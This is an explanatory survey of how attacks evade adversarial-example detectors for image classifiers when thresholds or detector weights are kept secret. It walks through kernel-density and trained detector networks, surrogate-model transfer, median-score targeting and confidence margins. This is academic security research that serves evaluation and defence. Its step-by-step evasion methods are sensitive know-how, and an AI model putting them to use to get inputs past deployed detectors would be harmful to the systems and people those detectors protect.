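# How attacks evade adversarial-example detectors whose thresholds are hidden

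## Detectors, thresholds and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change is often too small for a person to see. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and made it give any label they chose by flipping only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

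Early defences tried to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly. That proved difficult, so many researchers turned to detection. A detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects the input when the score crosses a threshold. Some defences rely on the attacker not knowing the threshold or the trained detector. Other researchers have since attacked such detectors without this information, and their experiments are the main evidence on how well secrecy protects them.

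### Logits and distortion

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. The final hidden layer outputs a fairly compact description of the image, in features the network learned during training. From these features the network computes one number per class, called a logit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) writes the logits as Z(x) and the logit of class i as Z(x)ᵢ. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's answer is the class with the largest logit. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute its gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the pixels moves a logit fastest. Most attacks take many small steps in such directions.

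Distortion is the size of the change. Let x be the original image and x′ the altered one, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Two measures recur:

- L2 distortion is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change: the square root of the sum of (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)² over all pixel values j.
- L∞ distortion is the largest change to any single pixel value.

L2 and L∞ distortion can differ a good deal. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting each number by 8/255, a common L∞ limit, produces an L2 distortion of about 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 produces a smaller L2 distortion of 1, but the L∞ distortion is also 1, which is the maximum. The other standard set in this literature is MNIST, 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

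### Setting the threshold

Write s(x) for the detector's score and τ for its threshold. The detector rejects x when s(x) > τ and otherwise passes it to the classifier. (Some detectors treat low scores as the suspicious ones, which reverses the inequality and nothing else.)

Designers usually set τ by choosing a false positive rate α, the share of natural inputs they are willing to reject wrongly. They score a set of clean images and take the (1 − α) quantile of those scores as τ. This requires no adversarial examples, so designers can set τ without knowing which attacks will come.

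*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (May 2026) describes SAEgis, a detector that follows this recipe. It guards a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a small added network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a few active features at a time, here 64 out of 32,768. It tracks the 256 features that respond more strongly to adversarial images than to clean ones, and its score N(x) is the average number of these features active in each piece of the image. With α = 0.02 and 100 clean images for calibration, τ is set so that about two of the clean scores lie above it. When calibration and test images came from the same set of natural photographs, a version that averages the score over three layers caught all 100 test images from each of three existing attacks,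 with at most one false alarm per 100 clean images.

The quantile is only as reliable as the clean data used to compute it. When the designers calibrated a single-layer version on everyday photographs and tested it on medical images, precision (the share of rejected images that really were adversarial) fell to 69.1 per cent in one experiment. The detector caught 92 of 100 adversarial images, which implies that it also rejected about 41 of 100 clean ones, against a target of two. A simpler mistake is to set τ on the same images used to fit the detector. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a detector calibrated that way appeared to catch every attack designed against it, but its false positive rate on held-out clean images was 77 per cent.

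Sample size matters too, even when the data match. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, apply a small correction: they sort n clean scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which for 100 images and α = 0.02 is the 99th. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a stricter rule, Neyman–Pearson calibration. It selects the lowest rank at which the true false positive rate has at most a small probability δ of exceeding α:

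k = min { r : Σᵢ₌ᵣⁿ C(n, i) (1 − α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ }

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. For δ = 0.05 and α = 0.02, such a rank exists only if there are at least 149 clean images. With a hundred, even if τ were set at the highest score, the true rate would exceed 2 per cent with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, which is above δ.

### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector rejects. Lowering τ raises both the true and false positive rates, so neither rate is very informative without the other. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for all values of τ. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random natural input. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing, and 100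 per cent means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

AUC can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would deploy. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) built a detector from a second network that checks the classifier's answer, with a separate threshold τ for each class at the 95th percentile of clean scores. They then attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Under this attack, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was about 79 per cent, but the detector caught only about 22 per cent of the adversarial examples at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and about 39 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent.

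The gap arises in the upper tail of the clean scores. Wan and Yang aim for a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and calibrate on 50,000 normal images, so the fifty or so highest-scoring images effectively set τ. A detector may separate typical clean images from typical attacks very well and still miss every attack that scores below those images. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommended in 2017 that designers report at least the true positive rate at a 1 per cent false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

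### Three attackers

All of these figures depend on who is attacking. The same 2017 paper distinguishes three attackers, following earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues.

- A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier but does not know that a detector is in place.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the classifier, the detector and all their parameters, τ included.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows which detection method the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

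Only the last two can mount an adaptive attack, one designed for the defence it faces. Headline results can obscure this distinction. Wan and Yang's detector caught 99.97 per cent of successful attacks with 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images. This is a very good result, but a zero-knowledge one, because every attack in that test targeted the classifier alone.

The label "grey box" is used for different attackers, so it is best avoided. In the review by Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a grey-box attacker knows the training data but not the classifier's architecture. In *DAFAR* (2021), the attacker has the whole classifier but is unaware of the defence. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (2018), the attacker has the classifier's weights and lacks only a set of secret values.

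### Four kinds of secret

"Limited knowledge" still covers several situations, since a defender may hide quite different things.

At a minimum, the defender hides only the threshold τ. The attacker may then have the entire scoring function s(x), and may be able to infer τ from the false positive rate used to set it, as the kernel-density case will show. A defender can also hide the trained detector, meaning the weights or reference data used to compute s(x). The attacker then cannot compute the score or its gradient and must work from a guess at the function.

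A secret key or signature is a value that the defender chooses and builds into the defence. In neural fingerprinting, for example, the defender trains the network to respond in a prescribed way to certain small changes of the input. The defender keeps these changes and responses, called fingerprints, private and rejects inputs around which the network responds differently. The method's designers calculated that an attacker without the fingerprints would face a search that grows exponentially with the number of fingerprints, and they concluded that keeping them secret ensures robustness. Their reasoning is based on Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything but the key is public.

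Unlike all of these, fresh randomness leaves no stored value to steal, because the detector draws new random numbers for each input. The attacker may know their distribution but not the draw. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) contrasts this with a network that adds one fixed random vector to every output. An attacker who knows what an output would have been without the vector can recover the vector by subtraction.

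### The attack objective and its margin

Many of the attacks on detectors build on the method that Carlini and Wagner introduced in 2016. The attacker picks a wrong class t and uses gradient descent to solve

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distortion, and the second measures how far the classifier is from the answer the attacker wants. The constant c balances the two. The attacker uses binary search to find a value of c large enough to change the label but not so large that it adds needless distortion.

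The confidence margin κ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed the runner-up's. Suppose the target class has a logit of 12 and the runner-up 7, so that the difference inside ℓ is −5. With κ = 0, the loss has already reached its floor, and the search can reduce the distortion until the target class only just leads. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the lead reaches 20. A larger κ therefore yields an adversarial example deeper inside the wrong class, usually with more distortion. Because the scale of the logits varies enormously between networks, a κ of 20 means little unless the network is known. In the 2016 experiments, the average total size of the logits was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one trained with a defence called distillation.

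κ provides a margin against the classifier only. To pass the detector as well, the attacker needs a second condition, s(x′) ≤ τ. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) sets out the same pair of requirements for malicious software: the altered program must look benign to the malware classifier and also keep the detector's score at or below τ. Since the second requirement is hard to impose directly, attackers usually add the detector's score to the objective as a penalty, with a weight λ that they adjust until both conditions hold. An attacker who does not have τ can still push the score down, but cannot check whether it is low enough.

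### Transfer

An attacker who lacks the detector itself can still train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, and submit the results to the real system. This can succeed because of transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to often work on another, even when the two had different training data. Carlini and Wagner simulate this attack by splitting the training data, using one half for the defender's model and the other for the attacker's.

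Raising the margin κ helps the attacker here. In the 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST classifiers on separate halves of the data and attacked the first. The share of adversarial examples that also fooled the second rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100 per cent at about κ = 20. When the second network used the distillation defence, reaching the same level required κ = 40.

An adversarial example transferred to another detector has to clear a threshold that the attacker never saw. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study of systems that flag faked images, the attacker measures progress relative to the threshold of an available detector. The resulting examples are then tested on other detectors, each with its own threshold, whose parameters, gradients and predictions the attacker could not access.

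### The case for hiding the threshold

Defenders have a reasonable argument for keeping τ secret. An attacker with perfect knowledge can lower s(x′) until it falls just under τ, and so adds no more distortion than necessary. An attacker who doesn't know τ can't tell when to stop. Stopping early risks rejection, and perhaps attention from whoever reads the rejection log. Continuing for safety's sake adds distortion, and may produce an image that a person would notice or that no longer fools the classifier. *DAFAR* also argues that real attackers seldom obtain everything about a model and its defences, because commercial software is confidential and comes packaged.

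The strength of the argument depends partly on the feedback the attacker gets after submitting an input, which may be nothing, an accept or reject decision, the score, or the logits. It also depends on how closely the attacker can guess τ from outside and how much extra distortion it takes to make up for a poor guess, both of which can be measured in an experiment.

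## Kernel density in the final hidden layer

Kernel density estimation was among the first detectors tested this way. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images and that adversarial examples lie outside it. If a network classifies an altered 3 as an 8, the features it has learned should still differ between that image and the 8s in the training data. Their detector therefore measures how densely training images of the predicted class surround the input.

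### How the detector works

Let φ(x) be the output of the final hidden layer for an input x, t the class that the network predicts, and Xₜ the set of training images with label t. The density around x is

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over all xᵢ in Xₜ

where |Xₜ| is the number of images in the set. Each training image contributes a value between 0 and 1, and the minus sign makes that value shrink with distance. An image at the same point as x contributes 1, an image at distance σ contributes about 0.37, and an image at distance 3σ contributes about 0.0001.

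The detector rejects x when the density is too low. Feinman and colleagues threshold the negative logarithm, s(x) = −log KDE(x), so high scores are suspicious and the usual rule of rejecting x when s(x) > τ applies.

The bandwidth σ sets how far a training image's influence reaches. If σ is too small, the estimate has gaps between training images, and if it is too large, everything looks equally dense. Feinman and colleagues recommend the value that makes the training data most likely. They work in the final hidden layer because deep layers arrange the classes more simply than raw pixels do. To check this, they followed a few MNIST digits through an iterative attack. With each step, the density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed.

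Kernel density worked well against attacks aimed only at the classifier. The version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that changes as few pixels as possible lowered the density of 98.4 per cent of MNIST images and 92.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Density works poorly when an image is very close to the wrong class, so the designers combined it with a measure of the network's uncertainty. The combination reached an AUC of 92.6 per cent on MNIST and 85.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 over all the attacks they tried.

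Carlini and Wagner repeated the zero-knowledge test with the version of their attack that minimises L2 distortion. The density detector still worked on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image 80 per cent of the time, and they concluded that the detector cannot work on that dataset.

That conclusion is probably too general. In *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Pang, Du and colleagues (2017) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on another CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, and density separated the resulting adversarial examples from clean images with an AUC of 95.3 per cent. The three teams used different networks, and the bandwidth σ may have differed too, so the 80 per cent figure may hold only for one network and one value of σ. Even so, an attacker who targets the detector directly can beat it on both datasets.

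### An attack that leaves out the threshold

To aim at the detector, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss to their usual objective:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) ), where ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − ε, 0 )

Here ℓ is the same classifier loss as before. The new term ℓ₂ is positive when the detector's score is above ε and zero otherwise. The attack sets ε to the median of −log KDE over the training set, so ℓ₂ is zero when the density around x′ is at least as high as the density around the median training image. The formula does not use the threshold τ.

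The two losses can be added safely because each has a floor. With a margin κ of zero, neither ℓ nor ℓ₂ can fall below zero, so their sum is zero only when the classifier no longer favours another class and the score is at or below ε. After that, the search can improve only by reducing the distortion. Without the floors, a very confident wrong label could offset a poor density, and the detector would catch the result.

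The logarithm also matters because KDE and its gradient are practically zero far from every training image, so gradient descent on KDE itself would make little progress there. Taking the logarithm gives it a usable gradient. If one training image lies much closer than the rest, the score is roughly d²/σ² plus a constant, where d is the distance to that image in the hidden layer. Lowering the score then means moving towards the nearest training image of the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner similarly describe the detector as, in effect, a nearest-neighbour classifier on a neural network's features.

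They ran the attack in two phases:

1. Solve the ordinary problem without ℓ₂. This gives an image that fools the classifier but that the detector usually catches.
2. Start from that image and minimise the full objective until the detector no longer catches it.

Splitting the work lets the attacker use a different constant c for each task. To save time, Carlini and Wagner also estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images instead of the full set.

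On MNIST the attack succeeded at a mean L2 distortion of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for the same network without a detector. This is an 86 per cent increase, enough for people to begin to notice that something is wrong with the image. The detector therefore had some value on MNIST, but little of it may have come from secrecy. An attacker who knew τ could have stopped before reaching the median, at a distortion somewhere between 2.05 and 3.81. Carlini and Wagner did not measure where, so hiding τ added at most 1.76 to the mean distortion.

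One experiment tested whether hiding the reference images makes the detector harder to evade. The defender built the detector from 95 per cent of the training data. The attacker had the classifier but not the detector, and built a separate density estimate from the remaining 5 per cent. For MNIST, with 60,000 training images, that is about 300 per digit. The attack succeeded with the same distortion as before.

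### Why the median is enough

Let m be the median score of natural inputs. A detector that rejects fewer than half of natural inputs must accept any input that scores m or less. If its threshold τ were below m, it would reject every input that scores m or more, which includes at least half of natural inputs. The attacker therefore doesn't need to estimate τ, only to know that the detector accepts more than half of natural inputs.

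Suppose that the scores of natural inputs follow a standard normal distribution. A false positive rate of 5 per cent puts τ at 1.645, and a rate of 1 per cent puts it at 2.326. An adversarial example with a score of 0 passes at both thresholds. It would pass even at a false positive rate of 30 per cent, where τ is about 0.52. To reject it, the defender would have to lower τ to about 0, which would also reject half of all natural inputs.

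Some detectors might also reject inputs that look too typical. An example with a median score gets past those too, while one with the lowest possible score may not. Attackers use the same idea against detectors that test a network's logits when they match the logits of natural inputs.

The argument assumes that the attacker's natural images have the same score distribution as the defender's calibration inputs. If the defender calibrated on medical scans and the attacker has holiday photographs, the median score of the attacker's images may lie above τ. The argument also assumes that the attacker can compute the score, or a good copy of it. This is easy for kernel density, which depends only on the classifier's hidden layer and a sample of training images. It is harder when the detector is itself a trained network with unknown weights.

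Small errors in either respect are usually harmless because the median is far below the threshold. In the normal example, the attacker's copy could understate the true score by 1.6 standard deviations and the adversarial image would still pass at a 5 per cent false positive rate. One common error is to score training images against the full training set, which counts each image as its own neighbour at distance zero and so lowers its score. The resulting median is a stricter target than necessary, so the attack needs somewhat more distortion but is less likely to be rejected.

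A defender can also set a separate threshold for each class. Classes differ in how tightly they cluster, so the median over all classes could lie on the wrong side of one class's threshold. The attacker can instead take the median over natural images of the target class alone.

### Aiming closer to the threshold

Reaching the median may take more distortion than the attacker wants. The attacker can instead stop once the score is just below τ, but this requires an estimate of τ. An attacker who believes that the defender chose a 5 per cent false positive rate can estimate τ as the 95th percentile of scores on natural images.

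For a sample of n images, the standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

√( p(1 − p) / n ) / f(q)

where p is the fraction of scores below the quantile, q is its value and f(q) is the height of the score distribution there. For standard normal scores this gives:

| Natural images scored | Median (0) | 95th percentile (1.645) | 99th percentile (2.326) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
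| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The error in estimating a percentile grows towards the tail because few images fall there. The defender's threshold τ has this error too, since it also comes from a finite sample. If each side uses its own 1,000 images, the difference between their estimates of the 95th percentile has a standard error of about 0.09. An attacker who aims two standard errors below the estimate, at about 1.46, would pass roughly 98 per cent of the time. With 100 images on each side, the same margin means aiming at about 1.05, still well above the median.

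The attacker cannot learn from the sample which false positive rate the defender chose. An attacker who assumes 5 per cent and aims at 1.46 will fail if the true rate is 10 per cent, because τ is then 1.28. The distortion needed to allow for this uncertainty depends on how hard it is to lower the score, which the defender may be able to influence.

### Reverse cross-entropy training

The attacker can aim for the median, but may not be able to reach it while keeping the image similar to the original. Pang and colleagues tried to make this harder by changing how they trained the classifier.

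Networks usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, −log F(x)ᵧ, where F(x)ᵧ is the probability that the network gives to the true class y. This loss rewards a high probability for the true class and takes no account of how the rest is divided among the wrong ones. Reverse cross-entropy does the opposite. For L classes it is

−(1/(L − 1)) Σ log F(x)ᵢ, summed over all classes i other than y

With ten classes, the loss is smallest when each of the nine wrong classes has a probability of 1/9 and the true class has a probability of 0. A classifier trained this way gives the true class the lowest probability, so Pang and colleagues reverse the sign of every logit before the softmax. The true class then gets the highest probability, and the nine wrong classes get nearly equal probabilities.

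Reverse cross-entropy trains the classifier to give all the wrong classes equal probability, which confines natural images to a thin region of the final hidden layer. Density is high only inside that region, so the attacker has to steer the altered image into it more precisely. This training did not make the classifier less accurate in the main comparison. On CIFAR-10, a 32-layer network had an error rate of 7.02 per cent with reverse cross-entropy and 7.13 per cent with ordinary cross-entropy.

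Pang and colleagues then ran Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack, with the same median target, on both kinds of network. Converted to the L2 scale used above, their results were:

| Dataset | Training | Attack images that missed the median | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 1% | 1.88 |
| MNIST | Reverse cross-entropy | 77% | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reverse cross-entropy | 12% | 0.85 |

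They concluded that an attacker must now add noise so obvious that people can easily filter out the resulting images. The improvement on MNIST is large, although Carlini and Wagner's attack had already needed a distortion of 3.81 on an ordinary MNIST network. The networks differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The case is weak on CIFAR-10, where 88 per cent of the attack images reached the median even with the new training and would therefore pass any usable threshold. It is also doubtful that people would notice these images, since Carlini and Wagner described CIFAR-10 images with a mean distortion of 1.1, produced against a different defence, as entirely imperceptible.

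The share of images that missed the median is also easy to mistake for a detection rate. In the example with normally distributed scores, an image with a score of 1 misses the median but passes a detector with a 5 per cent false positive rate. Some of the 77 per cent of MNIST images that missed the median may also have passed such a detector, but Pang and colleagues gave no figure for rejections at a realistic τ. The median is a convenient target for an attacker who wants certainty, but a defence looks stronger when its designers use the median as the test of an attack's success.

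In the published NIPS reviews of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2018), one reviewer found the ratio unclear and asked how much of the difficulty came from the detector and how much from the training. In the paper's tests without the detector, attacks on networks trained with reverse cross-entropy already needed much larger distortions, so some of the difficulty came from the training.

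Pang and colleagues also tried the attack with a confidence margin κ of 5. Every attack image then fell short of the median density, which they took as a sign that fooling both the classifier's confidence and the density detector is difficult. But every attack image also fell short on ordinary networks, on both datasets. Natural images of the target class generally combine a confident label with a normal density, and the attack puts no upper limit on distortion, so suitable images exist. The attack probably missed them because its search stalled, so its failure is weak evidence for the defence.

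Their transfer test hid much more from the attacker, who had neither the detector nor the classifier. The attacker trained a 32-layer substitute model and used it to craft adversarial images for a 56-layer target. Fewer than half of the MNIST images and fewer than 15 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images fooled the target classifier. In Carlini and Wagner's test with 5 per cent of the data, the attacker had the classifier, and the attack was no less effective. Keeping the classifier secret therefore seems to hinder attackers more than keeping τ or the reference images secret. However, the transfer attack used a margin of zero, and a larger margin would probably have fooled the target classifier more often.

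### Later tests of density detectors

No independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on reverse cross-entropy training, so the evidence for its resistance still comes mainly from its designers' own experiments. Such experiments have a poor record. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen published defences, most of which had withstood adaptive attacks by their designers.

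Density itself has not performed well as a score. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Such a network classifies many attack images correctly, so the paper measured how well the score separated its wrong answers from its right ones. Under a strong attack on the classifier alone, with an L∞ limit of 8/255, density had an AUC of 58.8 per cent, compared with 76.8 per cent for the classifier's own confidence. The comparison did not include reverse cross-entropy.

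A related detector did no better against an attacker who knew about it. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the training data, allowing for the data's normal spread. The attack in that study makes large, visible changes to an image without changing the model's label, so it poses a different problem from the one Feinman and colleagues set out to solve. The detector caught every such image when the attacker ignored it, but an attack that took it into account evaded it and succeeded just as often as before.

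A theoretical result also gives reason to doubt strong claims for detectors of this kind. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) proves that anyone with a detector that withstands all changes up to a distance r can build a classifier that withstands all changes up to r/2. The classifier uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the input, and otherwise searches within r/2 for an input that the detector accepts and uses that label. The search normally succeeds because the original image lies within r/2. Anything it finds lies within r of the original, where by assumption the detector never accepts a wrong label. The search may take impractically long, but it needs no further training data.

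Feinman and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 imply an accuracy of at least 43 per cent against L2 changes of up to 2.7. By the theorem, they also imply a classifier with the same accuracy against changes of up to 1.35. The best classifier known in 2021 reached 36 per cent. Either a simple density estimate had beaten years of work on robust classification, or stronger attacks would lower the 43 per cent. The theorem concerns whether evasive inputs exist, and hiding τ can only make them harder to find. For this detector, the attacker can already use the median to guide the search.

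## Detector networks with unknown weights

Anyone with the classifier and a few hundred images can rebuild a kernel-density detector. Other detectors are neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples, and the defender can keep their weights private. Carlini and Wagner tested three such designs, all from early 2017.

### Three trained detectors

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial examples, so a network for N classes has N + 1 logits. They trained an ordinary classifier, attacked it to get adversarial copies of the training images, and then trained a new network on batches of two-thirds clean and one-third adversarial images. The new network rejects an input when the extra class has the largest logit. On MNIST it wrongly rejected about 0.5 per cent of clean images.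 It caught over 99 per cent of images from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that shifts every pixel by the same amount, and 84 per cent of images from JSMA, which changes a few selected pixels. But a network trained only on the one-step attack caught fewer than 10 per cent of the JSMA images.

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to sort images into clean and adversarial. This detector was more than 99 per cent accurate, and it still caught the adversarial images after a second attack aimed at the detector. But a detector trained on pixel changes of 0.03 caught 99.97 per cent of attacks of that size and only 0.3 per cent of attacks with changes of 0.01.

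In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) proposed a small detector network that branches off an inner layer of the classifier and takes that layer's features as input instead of pixels. They froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. They also tested an adaptive attack that follows the gradients of both the classifier and the detector. At the weighting of the two that was best for the attacker, the detector did little better than chance, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Training the detector on such attacks raised its accuracy to over 70 per cent at every weighting.

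Metzen and colleagues called this attacker a worst case. A classifier often has to show its predictions to users, but the system typically uses the detector's output only internally. An attacker would therefore find the detector harder to study.

### Joining the classifier and the detector

An attacker with full knowledge can use the standard attack unchanged against the extra-class design, because that attack already makes the target class score higher than every other class, including the adversarial one. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.26, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network.

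For a separate detector, they built a single function that behaves like a classifier with N + 1 classes. Let Z_F(x) be the classifier's logits and Z_D(x) the detector's one logit, which is positive when the detector considers the input more likely adversarial than not. Then

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 12. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class gets a logit of 18, which is the highest, so G rejects the input. If Z_D is −0.5, the extra class gets 6, and G gives the same answer as the classifier. This works only while the largest logit is positive. The multiplication keeps G on roughly the same scale as ordinary logits. If the loss varied by orders of magnitude, no single constant c could balance it against the distortion.

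The threshold in this formula is zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half. For any other threshold τ, the extra class becomes

G(x)ᵢ = (1 + Z_D(x) − τ) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for i = N + 1

Carlini and Wagner use this form against a detector based on dropout uncertainty. An attacker who doesn't know τ has to insert a guess.

Using G instead of the usual logits, the attack evaded Gong's detector on MNIST every time, with a mean distortion of 2.31. Against Metzen's detector on CIFAR-10, the mean distortion rose from 0.169 to 0.227, but the images still looked the same as the originals. Both attacks used the detector's actual weights.

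### Attacking a copy

To test an attacker without those weights, Carlini and Wagner used the following protocol:

1. Split the training images into two halves.
2. Train a complete defended model on each half, using the same method. Call the attacker's model R₁ and the defender's R₂.
3. Attack R₁ with full knowledge of its weights.
4. Submit the resulting images to R₂ and count how many fool it.
5. Repeat the test with two undefended classifiers, as a baseline.

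The attacker gets no feedback from R₂ at any point.

On MNIST, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against the extra-class design, at a mean distortion of 5.3. It succeeded equally often against undefended classifiers at 5.1, so the detector added only 4 per cent to the distortion. Carlini and Wagner report identical results for Gong's detector. After training on Carlini and Wagner's own attack, both detectors caught about 98 per cent of new examples from it when the attacker ignored the detector.

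Hiding the weights raised the attack's distortion from 2.26 to 5.3, well above the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice changes to MNIST digits. But it also raised the distortion for the undefended network from 2.05 to 5.1, so nearly all of the benefit came from hiding the classifier, and the detector added only about 0.2.

Grosse and colleagues had run a similar test and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained substitute models on the same data as the target, and at most about 7 per cent of the JSMA images made on these substitutes fooled the defended MNIST network. The different attacks probably explain the different results. Carlini and Wagner's mean distortion of 5.1 suggests that they pushed their images far into the wrong class, while JSMA changes few pixels.

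Their experiment on Android malware shows how much knowing the method can help an attacker. Only 0.8 per cent of the altered programs fooled the defended network when the substitute was an ordinary classifier, compared with 35.8 per cent when the substitute also had the extra class.

Carlini and Wagner tested Metzen's detector against an attacker who had access to the classifier but not the detector. Even adversarial examples with a low confidence margin transferred 84 per cent of the time. A higher margin raised this to 98 per cent and increased the mean distortion by a further 28 per cent.

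These two figures are for MNIST, although Carlini and Wagner say that Metzen and colleagues claim robustness for their detector only on CIFAR-10, because it reads the inner layers of a type of network seldom used for MNIST. Carlini and Wagner give no transfer rate for CIFAR-10. The best detector they could train there caught 81 per cent of ordinary attacks at a false positive rate of 28 per cent, so it was hardly usable even against an attacker unaware of it. They also don't report testing the version that Metzen and colleagues hardened against adaptive attacks.

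### How much margin is enough

A copy of the detector gives slightly different scores from the original, so the attacker can push the copy's score further below the threshold than is needed to evade the copy.

Suppose the attacker knows that the real detector's score is never more than 1.5 above the copy's, and that the defender's threshold is between −0.5 and 0.5. The attacker lowers the copy's score to −2. In the worst case the real score is −0.5, which still passes at the lowest possible threshold. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact score or threshold, but lowering the copy's score far enough to allow for both unknowns distorts the input more.

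The copy's errors rarely have a firm limit. If they follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.8, an image that the copy scores exactly at the real threshold passes half the time. An image scored 1 below the threshold passes 89 per cent of the time and one scored 2 below passes 99 per cent of the time, so the first unit of margin helps far more than the second.

The confidence margin κ has this effect when the attacker applies it to G. The target class's logit, Zₜ, must then exceed the extra class's by κ, which is the same as requiring

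Z_D(x′) ≤ τ − κ/Zₜ

With κ = 6 and Zₜ = 12, the detector's logit must be at least 0.5 below the threshold. The attack can also satisfy the condition partly by raising Zₜ, which reduces the required gap to 0.25 at Zₜ = 24. An attacker who wants a fixed gap can instead use a lower τ in G.

The size of the copy's error is harder to judge than these examples suggest. The attack searches for images that the copy scores as harmless, so it tends to find images that the copy scores too low. The real detector will often score them higher, and comparing two detectors on natural images would miss this. A better method is to train two copies on different data, attack one, test the resulting images on the other, and increase the margin until nearly all of them pass. The attacker can do all of this without contacting the real system.

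### What the protocol gives the attacker

Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and has a training set similar in size and quality to the defender's. When the detector is a separate network, the attacker also has the classifier.

The protocol is only a weak test of a hidden threshold, because both models in the extra-class test reject an input when the adversarial class has the largest logit, and G, as written for the separate detectors, sets the threshold at a probability of one half. A defender with a much stricter threshold would force the attacker to use a larger margin, but would also produce more false positives.

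*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defences against an attacker who had training images but not the classifier. The attacker trained an ordinary ten-class substitute model. In the stronger version of the attack, the substitute was trained on labels obtained by querying the defence. Two of the defences reject inputs. BUZz runs several classifiers, each behind its own fixed, secret image transformation, and rejects an input unless they all agree. The Odds are Odd applies a statistical test to the logits of noisy copies of the input.

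The table gives the results for the attack that worked best on undefended networks. In these tests, the attacker could query the defence and had all the training images. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. An attack image counts as successful if the defence accepts it and gives it any wrong label.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: attacks that succeeded | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy lost | Fashion-MNIST: attacks that succeeded | Fashion-MNIST: clean accuracy lost |
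|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | – | 89% | – |
| BUZz, 2 classifiers | 25% | 8 points | 27% | 8 points |
| BUZz, 8 classifiers | 7% | 17 points | 8% | 16 points |
| The Odds are Odd | 42% | 21 points | 87% | 18 points |

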